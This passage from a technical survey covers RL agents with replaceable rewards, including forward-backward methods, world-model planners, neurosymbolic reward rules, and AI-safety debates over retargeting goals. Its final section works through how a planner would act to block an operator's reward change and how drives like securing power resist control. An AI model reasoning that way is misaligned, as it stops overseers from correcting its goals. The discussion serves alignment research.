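These planners can change goals easily partly because they let the operator specify only a narrow range of goals. They have no component that computes an arbitrary reward.

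### Answering any reward without search

The main rival approach accepts arbitrary rewards and does no planning when the agent acts. It relies on the fact that a policy's discounted visits to each state determine its return for every possible reward. In the nine-cell corridor, an agent that always moves right from cell 4 enters cells 5, 6, 7 and 8, and with γ at 0.9 the discounted weights of those visits are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. If the only reward is 1 for entering cell 8, the return is 0.729. If the rewards are 2 for cell 6 and −1 for cell 8, the return is 1.8 − 0.729 = 1.071.

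*Successor features* store such visits in compressed form. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as speed or energy use, with weights w. The agent learns the discounted total of each feature that a policy will collect, and any new weights then give the policy's value at once:

$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top w,\qquad \psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad Q^\pi_r(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

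This only works for rewards that the features can express, and somebody has to choose the features beforehand. To cover the goal of reaching any given state, the agent would need one feature per state.

The value is also correct only for the policy whose visits the agent learned to predict. In the corridor with a reward of 2 for cell 6 and −1 for cell 8, always moving right earns 1.071, while stepping in and out of cell 6 forever earns 9.47. The agent therefore needs to predict the visits under the best policy for each reward.

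Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learn the features and the policies together. Let M be the discounted visits that a policy will make to each state and action, and ρ the share of the recorded data that each one makes up. Their *forward-backward* method learns two networks, F and B, and a family of policies, one for each list z of d numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a;s',a')=F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

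Training uses only recorded transitions. When a reward arrives, the agent computes

$$z_r=\mathbb E_\rho\big[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\big]$$

by averaging over the records. Multiplying the visits by the reward and adding them up then gives F(s,a,z_r)ᵀz_r, which is the value of policy π with z = z_r. That policy always takes the action with the highest such value. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own value function is optimal, so the agent has the best policy for r without any search.

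The operator can also change a trained agent's goal by directly writing z, the single list of numbers that specifies that goal. To make the agent reach one state while avoiding others, the operator sets z to B for the target state minus a multiple of B for each forbidden state. Touati and Ollivier tested the method on mazes, a robot arm and the game Ms. Pac-Man.

The guarantee assumes perfect training. If training is imperfect, the loss in return is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, where ε is the average error in the ratio M/ρ. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.33. The ratio averages 100, so the networks would have to be accurate to about 0.3% of that average.

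### The limits of a fixed number of dimensions

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact solution needs at least as many dimensions d as there are combinations of state and action. The lamp environment would need 24, a grid of 64 by 64 cells with five actions would need 20,480, and a robot with continuous movements would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values are arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

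Touati and Ollivier explain that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. If B doesn't represent the lamp, a reward for lighting it produces z = 0, and the agent has no preference between actions. MuZero can leave out the lamp because its old reward did not depend on it, while a forward-backward agent can leave it out because B's list of numbers is too short. Designers can reduce the risk by training B only on the part of the state that future rewards will depend on, as Touati and Ollivier did for Ms. Pac-Man, where B covered only the player's position.

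Training can also be unstable because F and the policies depend on each other, and Zheng and colleagues found no guarantee that it converges. Their alternative learns F and B for the single policy that produced the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. This doesn't guarantee optimal behaviour, but it scored 24% higher on average than the original method in ten simulated domains.

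Jeen found that forward-backward agents overestimate the value of actions missing from their training data, and that the estimates rise as the dataset gets smaller or less varied. In one test, he removed every leftward movement from a maze dataset. The standard agent reached neither of two goals, though the remaining data were sufficient to learn how to reach them. A version that lowers its value estimates for missing actions reached both. The same kind of error makes TD-MPC2's search choose plans whose value it overestimates.

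A forward-backward agent accepts almost any reward, acts as fast as an ordinary policy and has no horizon beyond which it ignores rewards. But the same networks hold both its policies and its knowledge of the environment, so a change in the environment makes both wrong. A planner keeps the dynamics separate and can adapt to new layouts, but it is slow and its objective usually measures only the distance to a target. The evidence that planners do better in new layouts is indirect, because Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with HILP, not with a forward-backward agent.

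### How far the planners can be trusted outside their data

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) reimplemented several of these systems on one platform, because differences between implementations of the same planner often make results hard to compare. On Push-T, they trained every model on the same expert recordings. DINO-WM succeeded in 92% of trials, PLDM in 78%, LeWorldModel, a relative of PLDM with a simpler loss, in 94%, and TD-MPC2 in only 12%. Maes and colleagues suspect that TD-MPC2's planner chose actions unlike any in the recordings and that its predictions for them were wrong.

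Those recordings contained no rewards, but they showed an expert doing the task. The data were therefore still skewed toward one goal, like the replay buffer of an agent trained with rewards.

They then changed the appearance of the scene. These are success rates in percent:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
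| Colour of the background | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Size of the block | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Shape of the block | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The scores without any change are well below those in the first test, so the conditions were evidently harder, and DINO-WM's score had little room to fall. But the scores of PLDM and LeWorldModel fell from about 51% to 6% when only the background colour changed, which affects neither the goal nor how the block moves. An operator who gives such an agent a new goal may well lead it into scenes that differ from the recordings by more than a background colour.

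Maes and colleagues found that prediction error was a poor warning of planning failure, because the errors on trajectories where planning succeeded largely overlapped with those where it failed. A model's average accuracy is therefore not enough to show that it is ready for a new goal. Maes and colleagues also list consistency over long horizons among the problems that need progress. Most demonstrations avoid long horizons. Zhou and colleagues chose Push-T goals that the agent could reach in 25 steps, and V-JEPA 2 divides longer tasks among several goal images.

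### A reward head on a frozen encoder

In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) plan with predicted progress scores instead of a goal image. They train LeWorldModel without rewards on 3,000 episodes for each of four simulated tasks, then freeze the encoder. Next, they train a small reward head on images labelled by the simulator to predict task progress as a score between 0 and 1. The planner simulates 25 steps and adds up the predicted scores, with no terminal value. PlaNet plans the same way, but in *JEPA-TTT* the reward has no influence on the latent state.

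They studied what happens when the environment changes after training. They altered the dynamics in eight ways, such as rotating the direction of the agent's actions or delaying them. The frozen model then ranked plans wrongly. In their illustrations, it gave a higher predicted score to a plan that did worse when the agent carried it out. After the predictor learned from experience in the changed environment, it ranked the two plans correctly. Both versions used the same reward head, so the mistake came entirely from the predicted dynamics.

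The agent can learn the new dynamics without reward by comparing its predictions with the images that follow. Over 500 episodes, this cut the prediction error by 83% and raised the average score from 0.267 to 0.678. The 0.678 figure uses the best evaluation for each change in dynamics, and the average over the whole period was 0.571. Within one model, a large drop in prediction error accompanied better planning, even though Maes and colleagues found that the error on a single trajectory is a weak predictor of whether its plan succeeds.

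The experiment shows that an agent can relearn its dynamics while its goal stays fixed. Changing the goal while the dynamics stay fixed, by training a second reward head on the same frozen model, should require only a new set of labelled images. Zhang and colleagues had one score for each task and did not try this, and they state that the method is not designed for a reward that changes during use. A second head could also use only the information that the encoder keeps in its 192 numbers per image. Someone would still have to provide the labels, which here came from a simulator that knew the exact position of every object.

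## Writing the new reward in terms the model can read

A goal-neutral model is accurate enough to plan for rewards that weren't used in its training. It still stores each situation as unlabeled numbers, so an operator has to connect a new reward to those numbers.

One option is to label stored observations with the new reward and fit a reward head to them, as Sekar and colleagues did. The head may be wrong about states unlike its examples. Forward-backward agents compress such labels into a fixed list of numbers, which *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes as necessarily approximate.

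The operator can instead supply a target state, which requires no labels but cannot express a goal such as having the lamp lit regardless of where the agent stands. Alternatively, the model can predict a few named properties of each state, such as the agent's coordinates, and the operator can write the reward as a formula over them. The formula needs no training data and can express any reward that depends only on those properties, but it is useful only if the model predicts them correctly.

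### A reward computed only from named properties

Tamassia and colleagues built named properties into DreamerV3. Their *neurosymbolic* world model, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, keeps DreamerV3's encoder, recurrent memory, dynamics and image decoder. It replaces the reward head with two stages. A small network estimates, from the latent state z, how likely each possible value s of the named properties is. A fixed rule, which the user writes, then gives the reward for each s:

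$$p(r\mid z)=\sum_{s}p_{\text{rule}}(r\mid s)\;p_\phi(s\mid z)$$

For continuous properties, an integral replaces the sum. The old task appears explicitly only in the rule, so the operator installs a new reward by replacing the rule.

In a grid world where the agent earns 1 for reaching the cell (x_g, y_g), the property s is the agent's position (x, y). The network predicts the two coordinates separately, and the probability of a reward is their product:

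$$\Pr(r=1\mid z)=\Pr(x=x_g\mid z)\cdot\Pr(y=y_g\mid z)$$

If the network gives the goal's column a probability of 0.9 and its row 0.8, the predicted reward is 0.72. To move the goal, the operator changes x_g and y_g.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the coordinates are independent given the latent state. Suppose that, given the latent state, the agent is equally likely to be in cell (2, 5) or cell (5, 2). The product then assigns a probability of 0.25 to cell (5, 5), where the agent cannot be, so the agent would receive a false reward if the goal were there. Dreamer's latent state has a random part, which may reduce this problem if each sample corresponds to only one of the two positions.

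In a continuous space, the goal is a square area and the network predicts a Gaussian for each coordinate. Suppose the area is 1 unit wide and the agent is at its centre. With a standard deviation of 0.5, each coordinate falls inside the area with probability 0.68, so the predicted reward is 0.47. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the predicted reward is 0.91.

The prediction of whether the episode continues has the same form, and the operator has to replace its rule too. Otherwise the model would still end simulated episodes at the old goal.

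The properties need to cover only what the reward depends on. In the grid world they leave out the direction the agent faces, which does not affect the reward but determines whether the agent should turn or move forward. The policy and dynamics therefore use the full latent state. By contrast, the concept-based world model in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds a residual of unnamed numbers to its named concepts, because a predefined list is unlikely to capture everything relevant. The reward prediction also uses the residual, so part of an old reward could persist there, where an operator cannot rewrite it.

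### How the model learns the properties

Tamassia and colleagues compared three levels of supervision. With *full supervision*, the agent receives the correct properties at every training step, and an extra loss, −log p(s | z), penalises wrong predictions. With *partial supervision*, it receives them only in a chosen set of states, as if the building had position sensors in a few places. With *no supervision*, the network learns the properties only from the training task's rewards and episode endings.

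With partial supervision, the network can learn to predict the labelled positions everywhere, because no label contradicts it elsewhere. If one of those positions becomes the new goal, the agent receives false rewards in unlabelled cells. An added term that favours less confident predictions is meant to prevent this.

This term has its own drawback. If an uncertain network spreads its prediction evenly over ten values of each coordinate, every goal has a probability of 0.01, and the agent receives a false reward of 0.01 at each step. With DreamerV3's usual discount factor of 0.997, receiving that reward forever is worth 3.33, more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, the same prediction implies a 1% chance of ending at each step, which lowers the total to 0.77. Reaching a goal 20 steps away is worth 0.94, so the agent still does better by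 going there.

After the operator replaces the rules, the agent can choose its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, with no further learning, or it can train a new policy and value function in imagination with the world model frozen. The second option requires no relabelling if the properties are already correct.

### New goals in rooms and with boxes

The experiments used five environments, with three training runs for each agent:

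- Two versions of MiniGrid have four rooms of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 cells, which the agent views from above. It can move forward, turn left or turn right.
- Two versions of MiniWorld have four rooms in 3D, which the agent views from where it stands. In the larger version, each move and turn is half as big.
- In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and the named properties are the boxes' coordinates. The agent earns a reward only when all the boxes are in place.

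In the room environments, the agent started in random places and trained to reach the centre of the top-right room. The new goal was the centre of the bottom-left room. In Sokoban, the boxes had to go to targets on the opposite side.

On the original tasks, the agents with full or partial supervision mostly learned faster and more reliably than DreamerV3, which never reliably learned large MiniGrid or Sokoban. Without supervision, the neurosymbolic agent failed on the same two tasks. The supervised agents did equally well when the image reconstruction loss no longer shaped the latent state, while DreamerV3 failed badly. But without that loss, the latent state would also lose details that a reward outside the named properties might need.

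The first test of new goals used tree search, with 256 expansions of the tree per step and no value function. Easy, medium and hard tasks differed in the distance from the starting position to the goal, or in how many boxes the agent had to move. These are the success rates in percent, each from nine episodes:

| Environment | Full: easy | Full: medium | Full: hard | Partial: easy | Partial: medium | Partial: hard |
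|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, small | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| MiniGrid, large | 100 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| MiniWorld, small | 78 | 100 | 67 | 89 | 100 | 67 |
| MiniWorld, large | 89 | 11 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Sokoban | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

Overall, the agents succeeded in 75.6% of episodes with full supervision and 69.6% with partial supervision. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most of the failures probably come from the search. With three actions, there are 363 sequences of up to five moves, more than the tree can hold. Tree search can look deeper along some branches, but it has little to guide it while every simulated reward is close to zero. The corridor planner has the same problem with a short horizon and no terminal value. On the hard Sokoban task, the fully supervised agent's successful plans took an average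 of 72.5 more steps than necessary.

Tamassia and colleagues did not run DreamerV3 in this test because its reward head cannot be replaced without training. A DreamerV3 with a reward head fitted to relabelled data, like the planner that Rajeswar and colleagues tested, would have been a useful comparison.

In the second test, the researchers trained a new policy and value function in imagination. For the neurosymbolic agent without supervision and for DreamerV3, they also relabelled the buffer and trained new reward and continuation predictors.

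| Agent | Also trained for the new goal | Result on the five new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | nothing | learned all five, almost immediately |
| Partial supervision | nothing | learned four, struggled in large MiniWorld |
| No supervision | reward and continuation predictors | learned four |
| DreamerV3, dynamics frozen | reward and continuation predictors | learned none |
| DreamerV3, nothing frozen | the whole world model | learned one, small MiniGrid |

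The fully supervised agent had more information than DreamerV3 because it received the exact position at every training step, while DreamerV3's relabelled data showed only whether a state was the new goal. The agent without supervision lacked this advantage but still did much better than DreamerV3, so the structure of its reward predictor seems to help too. It learned the new goal in at least one environment where it had failed at the old one, which suggests that its model of the dynamics was better than its original policy. DreamerV3's failures on large MiniGrid and Sokoban are weak evidence about replacing rewards, since it had not learned the original tasks either.

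The tests of partial supervision used only new goals that were already labelled, so they don't show how well the method works when the goal moves to an unlabelled state, where errors are most likely. In the room environments, the labelled states were the centres of the four rooms, and one of these was the new goal. In Sokoban, the agent received labels only when all the boxes were on the old or the new targets.

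### Symbols that fit only the old task

Without labels, the training reward hardly constrains what the predicted coordinates mean. In a 3 × 3 grid with the goal in the top-right corner, the network predicts every reward correctly if it outputs the goal's coordinates in the goal cell and any other cell's coordinates elsewhere. Each of the eight non-goal cells has eight possible outputs, so 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) mappings predict the training reward perfectly. Only one of them gives the correct position in every cell.

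Suppose the operator moves the goal to the bottom-left corner, but the network has swapped the coordinates of that corner and the middle cell. The agent will go to the middle. If the network instead outputs the bottom-left coordinates in all eight cells, the model predicts a reward everywhere except at the old goal. Simulating more steps cannot reveal either error, because the simulated rewards come from the same wrong coordinates. The image decoder does not help either, because it reconstructs the image from the latent state without using the coordinates.

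Researchers call such errors *reasoning shortcuts*. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines one as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. In its experiments, concepts that a network learned by adding handwritten digits failed when the task changed to multiplying the same digits. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes reasoning shortcuts to symmetry in the rules, which lets a network swap two concepts without breaking any rule.

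*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more dangerous example. A car learns to stop for pedestrians and red lights, but nobody tells it which is which. Its network may output "red light" for pedestrians and still make every driving decision correctly. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

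The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) trained agents on tasks such as visiting a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order. The agents were given the task's rule but had to learn from rewards what its symbols meant. Because the order does not matter, the rule fits the rewards equally well if the agent swaps the symbols for the pickaxe and the door. This kind of shortcut remains even when the agent has observed every possible situation. Umili and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds all such shortcuts about a thousand times faster than trying every mapping from symbols to meanings, and it found extremely many in commonly used tasks. Marconato and colleagues explain that these shortcuts do no harm while the agent keeps its original task, because the symbols remain distinct and only their names are wrong, but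 they can harm transfer to new tasks.

Training on several goals removes some shortcuts. In the 3 × 3 grid, two training goals leave 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings that predict every reward correctly, and four leave 3,125. Eight of the nine possible goals are needed to rule out every mapping but the correct one. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses neural reward machines to learn symbols without labels. Its agent has to handle new tasks written in temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "reach the gem before the door".

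Labels are the most reliable remedy, but they take a lot of work to collect. Marconato and colleagues found that less laborious methods, such as favouring less confident predictions, either prevent only some shortcuts or come with no guarantee. An operator needs fewer labels if they train several networks that fit the task equally well and request labels only for the symbols on which the networks disagree, much as Plan2Explore uses disagreement to decide where to explore. If the network has only shuffled the symbols, a few labels are enough to rename them. Renaming cannot work if the network gives several situations the same symbol, as in the grid where eight cells share one position.

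### The user's vocabulary and fixed dynamics

Tamassia and colleagues assume that the user provides the list of properties, that both the old and the new reward depend only on those properties, and that the environment's dynamics stay the same.

All the new tasks used the same map or puzzle as the training task, so the results do not show what would happen if the map changed, for example if someone closed a door between rooms. The position readings might still be correct, but the model would simulate the agent walking through the closed door. As in the LoCA tests, the random starting positions also gave the agent experience all over the map, which an agent in practice may not have.

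An operator can write reward rules only about the properties on the list. If the list for the lamp environment contains only the agent's position, no rule can reward lighting the lamp. The latent state might still represent the lamp, because the agent reconstructs images, but to reward lighting it the operator would have to fit an ordinary reward head to relabelled data, as with any other Dreamer agent.

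A language model may be able to write the list instead. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) presents StateFactory, which uses language models to turn observations into a hierarchy of objects and their attributes, then uses this hierarchy to predict how close the agent is to a goal. On a benchmark covering five domains, its reward predictions were 60% closer to the true rewards than those of a critic model, VLWM-critic, and 8% closer than those of a language model acting as a judge. Planning with them also raised success rates over agents that act without planning, by 21.64% on AlfWorld and 12.40% on ScienceWorld, two benchmarks of multi-step tasks. With this method, nobody has to specify the properties by hand, but the model can still misread them. Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that large pretrained models sometimes fail to identify even basic visual concepts.

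## What replaceable rewards imply for controlling an AI system's goals

The agents in the earlier sections are small, and their designers know which part holds the reward. AI safety researchers disagree about whether much more capable systems will be as easy to redirect. In the experiments, a reward swap depended on three conditions. The world model had to be goal-neutral, so that it was accurate even for behaviour the old reward never encouraged. The agent had to choose its actions more by search than from a stored value function or policy; otherwise, the operator had to retrain the value function and policy. The operator also had to be able to state the new goal in terms the model represents. The positions below differ mainly over which of these conditions a very capable system will meet.

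### Abilities that generalize further than goals

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) argues that an AI system's abilities generalize further than its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its designers intended. He expects that some system will eventually become competent in fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that its intended goals will not carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

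His reason is that systems trained on many different tasks learn the same lessons about thinking accurately, because a simple logical structure underlies them all. He compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But a system's objective is a free parameter, and no similar well pulls it toward what its designers want.

In the nine-cell corridor, a planner whose model wrongly places cell 8 on the left will walk left, fail to find it, and correct the model. If its reward is wrong instead, it walks to the wrong cell and finds what it predicted, so it has no error to learn from. Zhang and colleagues' agent relearned changed dynamics by correcting its model from images, but no image could have shown that its reward head was scoring the wrong thing.

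Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. When they became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

He also expects a system's abilities to undermine goals that its designers added. Staying in operation helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it was trained to allow it. The same reasoning applies to replacing a reward. Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 4 with the old reward for reaching cell 0, and an operator will install the new reward after the next step unless the agent spends that step preventing it. Under the old reward, preventing the change and then going to cell 0 is worth 0.656, compared with 0.729 for going straight there if there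 were no operator. Accepting the change is worth 0, because the agent would then go to cell 8. A planner that looks far enough ahead and scores every plan by its current reward will therefore prevent the change.

The agents in the earlier sections could not have done this, because their models did not include an operator who edits rewards. PlaNet's reward was easy to replace, but that is no evidence that a system with a model of its operators would allow the same edit.

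If Soares is right that the goal is a free parameter, then goals can in principle be separated from abilities, and the hard part is setting the goal. The experiments support the other half of his argument less well. The cheetah that had learned to run forward could not run backward, so its abilities were as narrow as its goal. But Soares is describing systems that train in many settings, and Plan2Explore's broad exploration produced abilities that served several new goals.

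*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, compares his argument with the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Supervision also matters in small agents. In the LoCA tests, the agents could eventually correct a wrong reward head because they kept receiving the true reward, without which a wrong goal persists.

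### What an agent with many goals has to know

Soares assumes that general abilities will exist. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result about what such abilities require. In their setting, the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

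The agent is a goal-conditioned policy. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is the failure rate. An observer who knows only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate the probability p of any transition, with an error of at most

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In this method, the observer offers the agent choices between two bets. Suppose the lamp's switch works with an unknown probability p. The observer gives the agent the goal of either stepping left and then seeing the switch work at most k times in ten tries, or stepping right and then seeing it work more than k times. The first step only shows which bet the agent has chosen. If p is 0.7, the chance of more than 6 successes is 65%, so a good agent steps right when k is 6. The chance of more than 7 is 38%, so it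 steps left when k is 7. From the change between 6 and 7, the observer can infer that p is close to 0.7. An agent with no information about p could not reliably change its choice at the right k.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a similar bound for one transition at a time, which requires good performance only on goals that depend on that transition. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the two bounds compare as follows:

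| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error, Richens and colleagues | Largest error, Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.106 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.071 | no bound |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with a thousand sub-goals must still have learned accurate probabilities, except for those of rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be 0.021, about twice the probability itself, so such an agent may have learned almost nothing about rare accidents.

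The theorem does not apply to agents with only short-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that when goals must be achieved immediately after the agent's first action, even an optimal policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. If the goal is for a lamp to be lit on the next step, the best action is to press the switch whether it works 1% or 99% of the time, as long as nothing else lights the lamp. An agent planning over many steps has to weigh such probabilities against each other.

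An agent with a single goal is also exempt, because the observer can't offer it choices between goals. The corridor agent that always walks left toward cell 0 behaves the same whether steps to the right always succeed or succeed half the time. This agrees with the value-equivalence theorem, in which a model that only has to be correct for a few policies and value functions can be wrong about almost everything else.

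The premise is demanding, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violate it. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely on some goals. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to environments that the agent cannot fully observe and to agents that act partly at random with a failure rate below one half.

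Lu and colleagues also show that for any agent of a common type that is not optimal, and any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent does worse than that rate allows. They conclude that a real agent knows only parts of the world, and their method certifies which parts. But the tester has to supply the true probability of each transition, so the method can confirm an agent's knowledge of an environment only where people already understand it.

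The theorem is encouraging for replacing rewards because a system that can pursue many long goals must contain enough information to plan for others. But Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent might store a separate skill for each goal and never search. An operator could still reconstruct the world model from the agent's choices and plan in it with a different reward, but would have to search without the agent's skills.

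### Finding the search inside a trained system

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposes changing a trained system's goal directly. He assumes that future systems will contain a general search process that accepts different targets, and that their internal concepts will roughly match human ones. With good enough tools from interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, an operator could then locate the search process and the system's concept of the intended target, and connect the two.

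PlaNet is an ideal case for replacing the reward because its designers built the search and the place for the reward. Wentworth's proposal is for systems in which training produced both, and nobody chose where either would be.

The method would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system pursues something other than its training objective. Designers would still have to choose the right objective, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. He expects that operators will have to write the target in the system's own concepts, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". Operators would probably also have to repeat the procedure during training, before a partly formed search settles on a bad target.

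People who think learned values and skills are intertwined object to the first assumption. One commenter on Wentworth's post argues that search takes a lot of computation, so training will favour shortcuts. If a system compares only ten plans, or even a million, its behaviour depends mostly on what generated those plans. TD-MPC2's policy supplies some of its candidate plans, and MuZero's policy prior guides which moves the search tries.

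The commenter's example is A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. It ranks unfinished routes by their length so far plus an estimate of the remaining distance, and the estimate is specific to the goal. Wentworth replies that a system can generate such estimates for any goal by dropping some of the problem's constraints. For example, ignoring a maze's walls lets the system use the straight-line distance between any two points as the estimate.

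Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with evaluation rules specialised for winning. If someone changed its goal to maximising its number of pawns, those rules and its stored endgame solutions would be useless, and new ones would probably need a separate learning process. The commenter thinks a system with an unusual goal would therefore lose out in competition to systems with shortcuts built for their own goals. Others reply that systems this specialised would not be the dangerous ones, or that a retargeted system might be inefficient but good enough.

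Earlier sections contain evidence for both sides. HILP's learned distances are the kind of shortcut Wentworth describes, because they depend on the environment but not on any particular goal, and they worked every time when the goal was to reach a state. For other rewards, the stronger agents resemble Stockfish. Rajeswar and colleagues' planner was weak without a policy or value function, and MuZero mostly acted almost as well without its search.

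Some researchers doubt that a trained system has a single goal that could be replaced. They expect its motivations to consist of many separate computations, each triggered by particular situations and steering toward something that earned reward in training. Others usually reply that a search process with one simple objective is a more compact way to produce the same behaviour. Some who accept this argument still expect such a process to emerge only after training on a very large number of tasks.

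Wentworth and the commenter on A\* eventually agreed that one architecture could work, in which a system calls a general search routine on sub-problems and the operator replaces only the goal of the outermost call. Wentworth thinks people operate this way, since they can take on almost any task at work, though he adds that they mostly act from habit. The commenter still expected trained systems to be more tuned to their training than this suggests.

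### A cost module that designers write

Yann LeCun wants to build the separation into the architecture, so researchers don't have to look for it afterwards. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the design he proposed in 2022. Its cost module computes a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and cannot learn. It measures immediate problems such as damage or breaking a behavioural rule. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The agent plans with a world model to keep the total cost low.

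LeCun has kept to this idea. In a talk given while he was at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design not by fine-tuning", contrasting them with large language models. In his April 2026 slides, he describes agents that search for actions that accomplish a task within safety guardrails. He says the systems of his company, AMI Labs, use this method. The company also promises controllable and safe AI, and Brown University (2026) reported that it had raised over $1 billion.

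LeCun's position gives search the largest role of those discussed here. A planner applies a new cost or guardrail at its next decision, and designers can read the rule they wrote. But the critic is a value function, so the operator has to retrain it if the task's cost changes, as with TD-MPC2's value function.

The design may also make the world model less independent of the agent's goal. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* describes a further module, the configurator, which adjusts all the others, including the world model, to the current task. A world model that can be adjusted for each task need not be accurate for all of them at once, but it depends on the configurator to identify what a new task requires.

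Guardrails also depend on the accuracy of the model's predictions. Suppose the plans that score best on a task all break a rule, and the model misses the violation in one plan out of a thousand. A planner that compares 1,000 such plans has a 63% chance of considering at least one whose violation the model missed. A planner that compares 10,000, as PlaNet does for each decision, almost always considers one. These figures assume independent errors, so they only illustrate how searching more plans makes a guardrail more likely to fail.

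Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for agents that learn a world model, replied to LeCun in 2023 that the design leaves the hardest part unsolved, because nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. Some of the drives LeCun suggests would make an agent harder to control. If an agent is driven to avoid an empty battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Drives to avoid pain and satisfy curiosity can also make an agent harder to control, since people might cause it pain or keep it from satisfying its curiosity.

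LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding people's joy rewarding. Byrnes tried to work out how designers could implement them, perhaps by having people label video frames for joy, praise and pain, training a network on the labels, and freezing it inside the cost module. An agent that kept people drugged and grateful might then get a high score. The frozen network has to score situations unlike its training examples, and the critic has to score plans unlike anything in the agent's past. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for the plans with the best scores, including those that score well only by mistake. Making the module immutable prevents the agent from changing its goals, but also makes the designers' errors permanent.

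A fixed cost module also needs inputs whose meaning stays fixed. If it reads latent states and the encoder keeps learning, the same code may later represent a different situation, but the module will score it as before. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by freezing the encoder. Of the approaches that have been tested, Tamassia and colleagues' written rules are the most similar to LeCun's module. Their agent could pursue the wrong cell if the network misread a symbol, even though the rule was correct.

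Byrnes does see an advantage in knowing which part of an agent is the world model and which is the value function, since this allows interventions that a single undivided network does not. He believes a good intrinsic cost exists, because most people have kind motives that come from somewhere in the brain, but he thinks nobody can yet write it down. In response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might solve the problems Byrnes raises.

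### Who can change the goal

An agent whose reward is easy to replace has a goal that is easy to correct but also easy to corrupt. Sobal and colleagues turned an agent that approaches a target into one that flees a pursuer by reversing a single sign. The same edit would turn a fleeing agent into a pursuer, and a programmer could make it by accident. An agent that retains some of its old goal fails in ways its operator may recognise, whereas one whose goal has been fully replaced pursues a mistaken goal with its full ability.

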